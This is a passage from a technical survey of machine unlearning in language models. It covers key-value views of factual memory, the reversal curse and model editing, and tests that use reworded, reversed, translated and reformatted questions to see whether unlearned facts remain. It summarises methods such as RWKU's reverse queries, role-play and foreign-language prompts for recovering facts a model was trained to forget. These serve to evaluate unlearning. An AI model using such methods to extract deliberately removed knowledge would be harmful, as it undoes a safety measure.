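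Each unlearning step is also a training step, so it adds a key-value pair. The key is the model's activation on a question from the forget set, and the value is a push away from the answer. The push affects other questions to the extent that their activations resemble the key.

Retrieval can fail even when nobody changes the weights. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, asked GPT-2, an old, small model, to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and it answered "Paris". When they added the true statement that the Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago before the prompt, the same model answered "Chicago". They misled some Gemma and Llama models, also old and small, in similar ways, although one Llama model needed several repetitions of the statement.

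### Swapping keys and values between prompts

Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, applied the principle of encoding specificity to attention. They hypothesized that the query is the retrieval cue, the key is an index to the memory, and the value is the memory's content. They tested this on seven models with 7 to 20 billion weights.

For each factual prompt, they found another with a similar structure, the same number of tokens and a different answer. They then ran the first prompt, replacing its attention keys, values or both with those from the second. They made this swap only while the model processed the prompt, and the model generated the rest of its answer normally.

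| Taken from the second prompt | Result for the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Values | The second prompt's answer in 50% (OLMo 2) to 90% (Qwen 2.5) of cases |
| Keys and values | The second prompt's answer in 100% of cases |
| Keys | The right answer in about 30–40% of cases, without a shift to the second prompt's answer |

The last row resembles a failure of access, since the model often lost the right answer without replacing it with the other one. The first two rows are less surprising, because attention passes on only values, and keys just determine how much of each value it passes on. A model that receives another prompt's values is bound to receive much of that prompt's content. The experiment therefore measures how strongly the answer depends on the separate roles that engineers gave keys and values in the transformer. Changing only the keys may also have altered the content, because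 a disruption in an early layer can change the values that later layers compute.

In a second experiment, Dinh and colleagues looked for the words that serve as cues. They used passages from well-known books, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, that a model could continue word for word. They drew up three lists of 20 keywords for each book, one from GPT-4o, one from an existing tool for explaining model outputs, and one from the model's own attention keys. They then silenced these words by setting their keys to zero in a few attention heads, and compared the effect with that of silencing the same number of random words.

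Silencing keywords generally reduced word-for-word recall more than silencing random words. The difference was largest in OLMo 2, where silencing random words hardly affected recall, but the researchers intervened on every head in that model. The two Llama 2 models were exceptions, with almost the same recall for all three keyword lists. The existing tool's list reduced recall most, but it included common words such as "had" and "in", and silencing them also made the generated text more repetitive and less like human writing.

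Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of neurons and of 20 keywords was largely arbitrary. Their method also can't treat "White Rabbit" as a single term. Another problem is that a key of zero gives a word a neutral match, so attention can still read it.

The principle relates the cue at the test to the conditions of learning, and Thomson and Tulving controlled both. The larger gap is that Dinh and colleagues varied the prompt but not the training. They also changed keys that the model computes from the prompt, not keys stored in its weights. Their results are good evidence that recall in these models depends on particular words in the prompt. It would take a controlled training experiment to establish whether those words work because they accompanied the passage in training.

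### When the wording becomes part of the key

In a left-to-right model, words that come after a name cannot change the activation at the name's position. *Masked diffusion language models* don't have this restriction, because they learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens from the tokens on both sides. In "Daphne Barrington is the director of", followed by a hidden title, the activation at "Barrington" can therefore depend on the words "is the director of".

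In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) traced factual recall in LLaDA-8B. They hid both the subject and the answer, so the model could no longer predict the answer. Then they restored parts of the computation at the subject's position, using activations from a run in which the subject was visible. A score of 1 means the restored part brought back all of the answer's lost probability.

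Restoring attention in the first layer (layer 0) scored 0.238, restoring feed-forward layers 1 to 8 scored 0.781, and restoring both scored 0.943. To find out what layer-0 attention contributed, Guo and colleagues limited what the subject's tokens could attend to there. Allowing attention only to the words of the relation gave a score of 0.199, or 84% of the layer's full effect, while allowing attention only to the subject's other tokens gave 0.049, or 21%. The standard error on the 0.199 is 0.044, so the 84% is approximate, but the wording of the relation clearly matters most.

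Layer 0 thus merges the wording into the representation of the entity, and the next feed-forward layers use the result as their key. Guo and colleagues call this key the *factual access state*. It depends on the entity, on how the question words the relation, and on whether the question runs forward or in reverse. Questions about one fact can therefore produce a range of keys, whereas a model that looked up only the name would use the same key for all of them. The early merging also occurs in a second diffusion model, Dream-7B, but over the first six layers.

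Guo and colleagues also measured how strongly questions activate an edit fitted to one statement of a fact. On average, a reworded question activated about 61% of the edit, and a question about a different subject activated about 3%. The region is therefore far from the keys of other subjects, but a change aimed at one point in it is weaker elsewhere in the region. This also limits how well edits carry over to reworded and reversed questions.

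Left-to-right models can also build some of the question into the key, from words that come before the name. In Niwa and colleagues' prompts, the year came first and changed the activation at "Ronaldo". When they transferred this activation from a prompt with one year to a prompt with another, the model's preference shifted towards the right team for the first year. A general adjustment for the year, estimated from prompts about other people, produced at most about a quarter of this effect, so the year had mostly changed what the model retrieved about that particular subject.

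The year also reached the last position directly, without passing through the name. Among prompts where at least one of these paths helped, each path helped on its own in 73–82% of cases. Even for a single question, unlearning that blocks only one of two parallel paths can weaken the answer without removing it.

### Two small calculations

Simple versions of this kind of memory show how unlearning can silence one question and leave another working. In the first, a layer stores the title "A Journey Through Time" as a value $\mathbf{v}$ under two keys. The key $\mathbf{k}_1$ belongs to the question in the forget set, and $\mathbf{k}_2$ to a reworded one. Both have length 1, and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for unrelated keys and 1 for identical ones. The weights are

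$$W = \mathbf{v}(\mathbf{k}_1+\mathbf{k}_2)'.$$

Each question retrieves $(1+c)\mathbf{v}$, which is the value under its own key plus a share $c$ of the value under the other. Now an engineer projects out the first key, so that the layer no longer responds to anything in that direction:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W(I-\mathbf{k}_1\mathbf{k}_1').$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The forget-set question now retrieves nothing. The reworded question loses only the part of its key that overlaps with the first:

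$$W_{\text{new}}\mathbf{k}_2 = W(\mathbf{k}_2-c\,\mathbf{k}_1) = (1+c)\mathbf{v}-c(1+c)\mathbf{v} = (1-c)(1+c)\mathbf{v}.$$

The response falls to a share $1-c$ of its original size. If $c = 0.3$, it falls from 1.3 to 0.91 times the title's value, so 70% remains. If $c = 0.9$, it falls from 1.9 to 0.19 times the title's value, so 10% remains. Whether 10% is enough for the model to produce the title depends on how strong the competing answers are.

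This matches the case where the model had several copies of a fact and lost one. The copies become less separate as the keys overlap more, and at $c = 1$ the fact is gone. The facts that Chen and colleagues call inconsistent behave as though $c$ were low.

The second calculation stores the title once, under a feature $\mathbf{f}$ that every question about the fact shares. The forget-set question also has a feature $\mathbf{w}_1$ for its wording, and the reworded question has $\mathbf{w}_2$. All three features have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The original weights are $\mathbf{v}\mathbf{f}'$, so both questions retrieve $\mathbf{v}$. Suppose unlearning attaches a cancelling response to the first wording:

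$$W_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{v}\mathbf{f}' - \mathbf{v}\mathbf{w}_1'.$$

The forget-set question, $\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{w}_1$, retrieves $\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{v}=\mathbf{0}$, but the reworded question, $\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{w}_2$, still retrieves all of $\mathbf{v}$. In this outcome, the fact is intact and a learned response keeps the model from stating it.

Real training probably falls between these cases. A gradient step ties its correction to the whole activation, here $\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{w}_1$, not just to the wording. To remove the response to the forget-set question this way, training must subtract $\tfrac12\mathbf{v}(\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{w}_1)'$, which halves the response to the reworded question. The cosine between the two questions is also one half, so the remaining share is again $1-c$. If an unlearning update in LLaDA-8B spread to reworded questions as the edits did, about 39% of the response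 would remain, using the 61% in place of $c$.

The retain set can move training closer to the second calculation. If it contains other texts that use $\mathbf{f}$, training favors preserving the response to $\mathbf{f}$ and attaching the cancellation to $\mathbf{w}_1$.

If $c = 0$ in the first calculation, the model answers both questions exactly as it does in the second, so the two outcomes give the same test scores.

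### Where the comparison with human memory breaks down

Tulving's students had to remember an episode, studying a particular list. A language model's weights keep no comparable record of each time a fact appeared in its training data. The closest equivalent to an episode is the text of the current prompt, which the model can access through attention.

Chauvet (2024), in *Memory Traces*, gave Mistral-7B a memory test that Tulving and Michael Watkins had devised for people in 1975. The prompts presented 16 words in small batches, each beside an associated word or a rhyme. The model then had to recall the words from new associates and new rhymes. Of the words presented with associates, it recalled 49% when the cue was an associate and 11% when the cue was a rhyme. People had scored 52% and 45%. The model was also poor at producing rhymes in the first place, so its low score with rhyming cues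 may reflect limited knowledge of how words sound more than how it remembered the list.

Many of the model's errors were words strongly associated with the cue but not on the list. Chauvet concludes that the model preserves little information about where a memory came from. People can withhold a word that comes to mind but wasn't on the list, which this one small model often failed to do.

Repetition is another difference. Thomson and Tulving's students studied each word in a single context, whereas a language model may train on thousands of documents that mention the same fact, and each training step adds another key-value pair. The human experiments therefore offer little guidance on how far suppressing one cue weakens a fact learned in thousands of contexts.

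An auditor with access to a language model's weights can run experiments that a psychologist can't run on a student's memory, because the auditor can copy the model beforehand and restore it afterwards. They can remove one layer's output, ask a question and put the output back. They can also compare the same model before and after unlearning, and measure how much the network's activity on a reworded question overlaps with its activity on the original.

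## Reversed questions

When a model reads "Daphne Barrington", it gathers what it has learned about her at the end of the name. The question "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" doesn't contain her name, so the lookup has to start from the title. This makes the reversed question a useful test of unlearning, but a failure is easy to misread because language models often can't answer such questions even when nobody has tried to make them forget anything.

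### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues named this failure the *reversal curse* in 2023. They wrote training sentences about three groups of fictional celebrities, with 30 facts per group and 30 wordings of each fact. The name always came before the description in the first group and after it in the second. The third group had both orders, in separate sentences, so that the model could learn that such facts work both ways. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences, then asked it about the facts that had appeared in only one order, using wordings that were not in the training data.

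| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model can have partial knowledge and still answer wrongly. But when the prompt gave the description, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the same data. Larger datasets, other model sizes and a question-and-answer format did not help.

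With real facts the gap was smaller. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when given her name. This is weaker evidence, because Berglund and colleagues did not know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid questions about private individuals. However, early Llama models without such training had a similar gap.

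The reversal curse affects facts stored in the weights, not facts in the prompt. If the prompt states that Barrington directed the work, GPT-4 can say who directed it. An auditor who includes the forward statement as a hint is therefore testing reading comprehension rather than recall. A model that reasons in writing might also think of Barrington as a candidate, recall her work through the forward route, and notice that the title matches. Its correct answer would show that the fact is stored, but not that the title alone retrieves the name.

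Small open models still failed on reversed questions in experiments from 2026. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B with ordinary next-token training on data that stated many facts in both directions. The model answered close to 0% of reverse questions correctly when the fact had appeared in only one direction. These experiments used models far smaller than the strongest ones of 2026, and facts the models had only just learned, so they don't measure how often the largest models fail.

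The answer probably depends on the fact. A large training corpus contains famous facts in both orders, so a model can learn each direction separately. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes capable models that fail in reverse on text they have seen mostly in one order, such as lines of song lyrics. Maini and colleagues took a private person with a single Wikipedia mention as the typical case for unlearning. A model is much more likely to have learned facts about such a person in one direction only.

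### Why forward training leaves the reverse question alone

Let $N$ be the name, $R$ the words "is the director of" and $T$ the title. A next-token model's log-probability for the whole sentence is a sum of three terms:

$$\log P(N,R,T) = \log P(N) + \log P(R\mid N) + \log P(T\mid N,R).$$

Training raises all three terms of the sum. Answering the forward question depends on the last term. Answering the reverse question depends on the probability of $N$ after a text that contains $T$, which is not in the sum. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) explains the reversal curse in terms of training labels, the tokens that a model should predict. The name is a label predicted from the title only when the title comes first in the sentence, so rewordings that keep the name first do not train that prediction, however many there are.

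For a reasoner who followed the rules of probability, the forward fact would settle the reverse one. By Bayes's rule,

$$P(N\mid T) = \frac{P(N)\,P(T\mid N)}{\sum_n P(n)\,P(T\mid n)},$$

where $n$ runs over everyone who might have directed the work. Suppose there are 100 equally likely directors, and the title has a probability of 0.9 given Barrington and 0.001 given anyone else. The title then points to Barrington with a probability of about 0.90. If unlearning lowered her 0.9 to 0.001, that would fall to 0.01, and forgetting in one direction would bring forgetting in the other. But a language model does not work out its reverse answers from its forward ones. It computes each prediction from the text so far, and next-token training on the forward sentence has no term that makes the two agree.

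A missing term doesn't quite prove that nothing changes, because all predictions share the same weights and raising one might raise another. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) settles this for a simplified one-layer transformer that attends equally to the entity and the relation, and represents "directed by" as the exact opposite of "directed". Suppose the network trains on forward facts alone and its training problem has a single best solution. Then on a reverse question, the *margin*, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one, is exactly zero for every wrong person, so the title in the question makes no person more likely than another. Berglund and colleagues had already measured the same result in GPT-3.

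Ma and colleagues then reduced the reversal curse without adding any reversed facts to the training data. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an *identity bridge*. This made the reverse margin positive in the simplified network and raised the accuracy of a real model with a billion weights from near zero to about 50% on reverse questions.

A calculation with one person and one work shows why such empty sentences can matter. Put the associations in a matrix, with a column for each input (name, title) and a row for each output (name, title):

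$$M = \begin{pmatrix} a & x \\ 1 & b \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 1 is the forward association, from name to title, and $x$ is the reverse one. In Ma and colleagues' setting, gradient descent tends towards the smallest matrix that fits the training data, by a measure called the nuclear norm. For a matrix of this shape, the norm is

$$\sqrt{1+a^2+b^2+x^2+2\,|ab-x|}.$$

With forward training alone, $a$, $b$ and $x$ are free, and the norm is smallest when all three are zero. The identity sentences require the name and the title each to retrieve itself, so $a=b=1$. The norm is then about 2.24 if $x=0$ and reaches its minimum of 2 at $x=1$, so the minimum-norm matrix includes the reverse association even though no sentence stated it. The calculation leaves out the relation and all other people, but it suggests that auditors can't rule out a reverse route just because the forget set contains only name-first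 sentences.

### Hiding the name during training

Training can also include the missing prediction directly. *Masked language modelling* does this by hiding random words and training the model to restore them, as in masked diffusion models. When the name in the Barrington sentence is hidden, the model has to predict it from the title.

Coda-Forno and colleagues trained BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model, in this way on three datasets, and a small network from scratch on a fourth. They also adapted the idea to left-to-right models by putting a copy of the sentence, with a gap in it, before the complete sentence. They then asked for held-out facts in reverse. As a check, they repeated the training but never hid the answer to the reverse question, which for the celebrities is the name. The results below are for the three datasets where this check was possible.

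| Facts | Masked language model | Left-to-right model with masking | Answer item never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows the paper's strongest result. The models could not answer any reverse questions unless training had made them predict the name, even though they still saw the name and title together and learned to restore other hidden words.

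Psychologists would ask whether a model that can answer a question in both directions stores the fact as one unit or two links. Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded activity in the feed-forward layers just before the model answered each question. The activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reverse. They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish the change in activity between a fact and its reverse from the change between that fact and an unrelated one. The classifier could not do this in the left-to-right model. They conclude that the two directions behave like separate entries.

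This evidence is indirect. One recorded state leads to a title and the other to a name, so they would differ somewhat even if both drew on a single stored fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier could detect only linear patterns. They also did not delete one entry to see whether the other survived, which is the question for unlearning.

A theoretical account of masked diffusion models points to the same conclusion. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) note that masking alone does not fully explain the models' success, because it trains them to fill a gap before the title, whereas the reverse question has the gap after it. In their one-layer model, a table stores how strongly each input token supports each output token, regardless of position, and attention determines how much of that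 support reaches the gap. Training with the gap on one side therefore helps with the gap on the other. But "title supports name" and "name supports title" are still separate cells in the table, so lowering the title's probability given the name changes the cells with the name as input but not the cell with the title as input.

### Editing a fact and asking for it backwards

Model editing gives a more direct test of whether a change in one direction reaches the other. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, built a benchmark called BAKE to test this and later extended it to newer models. A typical edit changes "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the capital of England". The reverse question is "What is the capital of England?", and Paris now counts as the correct answer.

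AlphaEdit, one of the strongest editing methods tested, gave Llama 3 8B the new forward answer in 98.45% of cases but the new reverse answer in only 0.88%. Reverse answers rarely changed because most methods did not raise the probability of the new answer, and none lowered the probability of the original one much. The only method that did well, with 51.78% on reverse questions, puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Most of its failures were returns to the original answer, so what the weights contain can override even a fact in the prompt.

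Guo and colleagues edited both directions in two masked diffusion models. They generated variants of a single statement, some with the object hidden and some with the subject hidden, then fitted one value for each direction and wrote both values into the early feed-forward layers. The scores below are for BAKE's reverse questions.

| Edit | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
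| Forward only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Forward and reverse, one view of each | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Forward and reverse, many views | 63.2% | 83.6% |

Standard editors for left-to-right models gained less than three points on GPT-J and Llama 2, but that comparison varies both the method and the kind of model. The table's second row is more informative because it shows that a forward edit did not carry over to reverse questions even in models that can represent both directions. On average, a reverse question activated a forward edit in LLaDA-8B at 8% of full strength, compared with about 61% for a reworded forward question.

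But edits carry over in some models. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, trained small transformers from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented families. The data included every relation for half of the families, but left out who was whose father or mother for the other half. A model could infer the missing facts from the remaining ones, such as who was whose son. Every model learned its training data perfectly. With strong weight decay, which keeps weights small, some models also got nearly all the missing facts right, while others trained with the same settings but a different random start did not.

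In a model that had escaped the curse, Kim and colleagues found that they could score a possible fact with the formula

$$f_r(s,o) = \mathbf{s}'M_r\,\mathbf{o},$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{o}$ are the model's activations for two people and the matrix $M_r$ stands for a relation such as "husband". Swapping the people and transposing the matrix gives the same number, so the transposed "husband" matrix serves as the matrix for "wife". The researchers checked this and it worked. In such a model, one structure supports both directions.

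They then edited one layer of each model to change who a woman's husband was. Both kinds of model learned the new answer almost perfectly. In models without the reversal curse, the edit also updated the answers to the reverse question (who is the new husband's wife?) and to the question of who the children's father was, but it almost never did so in the others. Across models, the accuracy of the best-fitting matrices predicted how far edits spread ($R^2 = 0.939$).

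This is good evidence that separate storage is not inevitable in a transformer. But it comes from models of about 200 million weights trained only on tidy family records, and Kim and colleagues say they have not verified whether large pretrained models contain such structures. The results from BAKE suggest that the models it covers lack them for most facts.

BAKE tests whether an editing method has installed a new reverse answer, often in competition with an established answer, and doesn't measure forgetting. After the edit about Paris, it asks for the capital of England. To learn whether the model can no longer recall the old fact in reverse, a tester would have to ask for the capital of France and see whether the model still answers Paris. Unlearning has to remove an old answer, and the difficulty of installing a new one is little evidence of how difficult that is.

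### What each unlearning objective changes

The training text determines which predictions an unlearning method can change directly. With question-and-answer data, engineers usually compute the loss on the answer alone, so if the forget set contains only the forward question about Barrington, the objective doesn't include the reverse question.

Some methods compute the loss on every token of a text. On the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", gradient ascent then lowers all three terms of the earlier sum, including $\log P(N)$, so the model becomes less likely to start a text with "Daphne" or to continue "Daphne" with "Barrington". This could make it fail the reverse question, whose answer is that name, even though the sentence never trained it to predict the name from the title. An auditor can check for this by asking other questions whose answer is Barrington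 and that the model should still be able to answer. If it fails those too, it has trouble producing the name, and its failure on the reverse question is no evidence that the connection between the name and the title is gone.

A longer document can put the title before the name, as in "'A Journey Through Time' opened last week, and its director, Daphne Barrington, was there". A loss on the whole text then includes predicting the name from the title, which is the prediction required to answer the reverse question.

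| Unlearning method and text | What training pushes directly | Expected effect on a reverse question that worked before |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent or NPO, answer to the forward question only | Title after the name: down | Little, if the model stores the directions separately |
| Gradient ascent or NPO, whole sentence with the name first | The same, and the name itself: down | Some loss, perhaps for every question with this answer |
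| Gradient ascent or NPO, documents with both orders | Both directions: down | Loss |
| Refusal training on the forward question | "I don't know" after that question: up | Little, unless the refusal spreads to similar questions |
| RMU on documents | Activations on the text: towards a meaningless signal | Loss if the question produces similar activations |

The predictions in the last column could be wrong, because shared weights can spread an update further than the objective requires, and a method that damages the whole model will lower every score. In a model like those of Kim and colleagues, the first row would also be wrong, since a change to the shared structure could remove both directions.

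The small matrix from the identity bridge suggests how an unlearned model could differ from the reference model on reversed questions. Training that never included the forward fact would leave $x$ at zero, since nothing would connect the name and the title. An unlearned model starts with $x = 1$, and forward-only unlearning requires only the other entry to fall. Both models would fail the forward question, but the unlearned model could still name Barrington from the title.

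### Unlearned models on reversed questions

Direct tests are scarce. Of the two benchmarks that include them, *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is the more useful. It tests how well unlearning methods remove knowledge of famous people from a model, given only their names. Jin and colleagues had the original model write descriptions of each person and used these as the forget set, so gradient ascent and NPO trained on whole texts. For refusal training, the model also wrote the questions.

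They then tried nine ways of getting the information back. One, which they call a *reverse query*, is a question that mentions facts connected with the person and has the person as its answer. For Stephen King, it might be "Who wrote *The Shining*?" The other eight include role-play, multiple choice and foreign languages. The scores below measure how much of the right answer's wording appears in the output of Llama 3 8B, averaged over 100 people whom the model was made to forget one at a time.

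| | Ordinary questions | All nine attacks together |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.6 | 46.7 |
| NPO | 21.0 | 24.8 |
| Refusal training | 13.4 | 22.8 |

Jin and colleagues list reverse queries among four types of attack that were effective at bringing back unlearned knowledge. The scores in the table combine all nine types, so we can't isolate the effect of reversal. NPO held up better than gradient ascent. The gap between ordinary questions and attacks was 3.8 points for NPO and 15.1 for gradient ascent.

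RWKU's reverse queries are worth taking seriously because Jin and colleagues kept only questions that the original Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. The reverse route therefore existed before unlearning, and a correct answer afterwards means that it survived, unless the model guessed. Some correct guesses are likely, because the people are among the most famous in the world. A reference model trained without any text about Stephen King would show how often questions about him can be guessed, but training such models for 200 celebrities would be too expensive.

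Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) introduce the other benchmark, UGBench, in *Erasing Without Remembering*. They require a model that has unlearned "Who is the son of Prince Charles?" to stop answering "Prince Charles" when asked for Prince William's father. The test has 96 facts to forget and 289 to retain, and they applied 13 variants of seven methods to two small models, Phi-1.3B and Llama 2 7B. The losses cover only the answer, so this setup is close to the first row of the table of predictions.

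Wang and colleagues conclude that existing methods generalise poorly on the dataset containing these facts, which also includes questions that use aliases or ask about related facts. Separate storage would predict this result, but the result doesn't establish separate storage. They fine-tuned their comparison model without the forget set, but Llama 2's original training data presumably included facts about the British royal family in both directions. If the comparison model can also name William's father, it is a poor standard for removal.

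Some evidence suggests that reverse questions can recover facts from unlearned models, but there isn't enough to say how often this happens or which methods prevent it. In a cleaner experiment, researchers could teach a model invented facts in both orders, confirm that it answers both questions, unlearn only the forward question, and compare its reverse answers with those of a reference model. Teaching half of the facts in forward order only would show how the model fails on reverse questions it never learned to answer.

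### When the reverse question never worked

That last comparison matters because a model may fail reversed questions even before unlearning. If the training data always put Barrington's name before the title, the model probably never could say who directed the work, so even a hundred such failures after unlearning are no evidence of removal.

The error can be large. Suppose a model answers 33 of 100 reverse questions about facts like those about celebrities' parents, as GPT-4 did, and an unlearning method has no effect on the reverse direction. The auditor finds that the model fails 67 of the 100 questions and reports that two thirds of the knowledge has gone. If the method instead cuts the right answers from 33 to 5, the raw failure rate is 95%. The informative figure is about 85%, because the model lost 28 of the 33 answers it used to give.

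The remedy is to ask the same question of the model before unlearning.

| Before unlearning | After unlearning | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The reverse route survived, if the reference model fails |
| Right | Wrong | Unlearning removed or blocked the route, or made the name hard to produce |
| Wrong | Wrong | Nothing about removal |
| Wrong | Right | Perhaps a lucky guess, so the auditor should repeat the question |

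An auditor without the original model can't fill in the first column. Reading the forget set helps only a little, because the model may have learned the fact from other documents, and the identity bridge shows that a reverse route can appear even when no document states the fact in reverse. The developer may also have trained the model on reversed text. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* proposes this remedy and reports that some versions, such as reversing word order while keeping names intact, eliminated the curse in certain cases.

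Probabilities can make some cases in the third row usable. A model may rank the right name above other names without ever producing it, and a fall in that ranking after unlearning would be informative. GPT-3 showed no such preference for the facts that Berglund and colleagues taught it, so there would have been nothing to measure in that case.

The trap also illustrates Tulving and Pearlstone's distinction between having a fact available and being able to reach it. Before any unlearning, the model can say what Barrington directed but can't name the director when given the title. Nobody would infer from this that the fact was missing, because the model still answers the forward question. Once unlearning has suppressed the forward answer, the reverse failure looks like confirmation that the fact is gone, even though the model already failed the reverse question before unlearning.

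### Relations without a single inverse

Some reversed questions are bad tests for a simpler reason. "A is B" is shorthand, and reversing it doesn't always give a true statement. For example, a violin is an instrument, but an instrument isn't necessarily a violin. Jeon and colleagues therefore restrict the reversal problem to questions whose answer follows from the forward fact.

For other relations, the reversed question has several right answers. Xu and colleagues give the example of Kafka's *The Trial*. A model that answers *The Metamorphosis* when asked what Kafka wrote is right, but its answer doesn't show whether it has forgotten *The Trial*. The forward question can also have several right answers. In UGBench's example, it has two because Prince Charles has two sons, while the reverse question has one.

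A direction with several correct answers may also be harder to learn, even with direct training. In *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, Sahasrabudhe (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on pairs of random strings, with a separate model for each direction. When five strings shared one partner, the model that had to produce the five ended 2.07 nats above the lowest possible loss, compared with 0.91 for the model that produced the shared partner. With one-to-one pairs there was no gap between directions, but both models ended 3.60 nats above the minimum, so neither had learned its direction well. In a GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text, the gap with five strings shrank to 0.06. A low reverse score on such relations may therefore reflect how hard the reverse direction was to learn.

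For relations like authorship, Xu and colleagues ask a yes-or-no question instead, such as whether Kafka wrote *The Trial*. After the edit, the correct answer to all of these reverse questions is "yes", so an edit that only made the model more inclined to agree would raise the score. An auditor who uses this format to test unlearning also needs to ask about books Kafka didn't write.

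## Reworded, translated and reformatted questions

Rewording or translating a question doesn't change which part of the fact it asks for, as reversing it does. Neither does making it multiple-choice, so that the answer is the letter beside the right title instead of the title itself. RWKU's combined scores from 2024 don't show how much each of these changes matters, but later studies changed one feature of the question at a time.

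### Other wordings

TOFU comes with reworded versions of its forget-set questions. In *TULIP* (2026), NPO and its later variant SimNPO scored much lower on the forgetting test with these questions than with the originals. *TULIP*'s proposed method changes the activations at the layers where the answer becomes readable, and its score held up when the wording changed.

A model may fail one wording of a question and answer another. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) therefore count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails every version of the question. They wrote 100 questions about lesser-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars and the eruption of Krakatoa, and had language models reword each one 15 times. They asked every rewording twice, once alone and once after three other questions with their answers, and had another model judge the replies. Before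 unlearning, Llama 3.2 3B got 76% of the facts right at least once, 31 points more than with a single question. After unlearning, asking every version raised scores by up to 43 points over a single question.

The rise for the original model shows that some of the increase comes from having 30 attempts. If a model that knew nothing guessed right 1% of the time, and its guesses were independent, it would get $1-0.99^{30}$, or 26%, of the facts right at least once. Singh and colleagues found many yes-or-no questions in TOFU, and on those a guessing model would get nearly every fact right at least once. They avoided such questions but had no reference model to show how often a model could guess the answers to the rest.

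Failing every rewording does not prove that the knowledge was removed either. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a filter that works while the model is running. It compares the meaning of each question with the forget set and redirects the model's activations if they match. On a small Llama model, original and reworded questions gave identical results. The filter uses a tool that represents paraphrases similarly, so it is designed to catch rewordings even if the weights still hold the fact.

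### Other languages and scripts

Lizzo and Heck tested translation with a version of TOFU in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese. They also wrote the Hindi and Chinese questions in Latin letters. They used their UNLEARN method to make a model forget 20 authors in one language, then asked about the same authors in the others. The table gives their results for Llama 3, where a p-value above 0.1 is a pass. It also gives the gap $D$ between the model and the reference model, which we can calculate from the p-value if we assume 300 questions per model.

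| Language of the test | Gap before unlearning | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in Hindi script |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.34 | 0.08 (p = 0.257, pass) | 0.15 (p = 0.002, fail) |
| Spanish | 0.31 | 0.09 (p = 0.197, pass) | 0.19 (p = 0.00004, fail) |
| Italian | 0.35 | 0.08 (p = 0.249, pass) | 0.22 (p = 0.0000009, fail) |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 0.30 | 0.09 (p = 0.174, pass) | 0.10 (p = 0.090, fail) |
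| Hindi, native script | 0.35 | 0.11 (p = 0.040, fail) | 0.09 (p = 0.154, pass) |

Unlearning in English passed everywhere except in native-script Hindi, where it still closed most of the gap. Unlearning in Hindi transferred poorly, leaving between 45% and 62% of the gap in the three European languages. Lizzo and Heck also found weaker forgetting in native scripts than in Latin letters for other models, and for Chinese.

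The test detects any difference from the reference model, including damage, so a failed test doesn't quite establish that the information is still accessible in that language, though they take it as a sign that it is. After unlearning in English, Llama 3's utility in native-script Hindi fell by 31%, so damage could account for part of the remaining gap. Neither score measures how many Hindi questions the model still answered correctly.

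Poor translations could also have produced the pattern, so Lizzo and Heck had fluent bilingual reviewers check 400 examples in each version. The reviewers found that 93.25% to 99.25% of the examples, depending on the version, preserved the facts and the author's identity. Every version that could be scored automatically for translation quality got at least 0.86. Reviewers rated native-script Hindi slightly higher than romanized Hindi (96.5% against 94.25%), but native-script Hindi failed the forgetting test and romanized Hindi passed, the opposite of what we would expect if translation errors had produced the pattern.

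These results cover one unlearning method, and Lizzo and Heck don't claim that other methods would fail to the same degree. The larger study behind these results, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), compared six other methods between English and Spanish on three multilingual models. None passed in the language that wasn't used for unlearning. In many cases, the model was too damaged for the failure to mean much. After NPO in English, Llama 3's utility in Spanish fell from 0.59 to 0.09. FLAT, which needs only the forget set, left utility in Spanish at 0.42. It reduced the gap in English from 0.34 to 0.10, but in Spanish only from 0.31 to 0.30.

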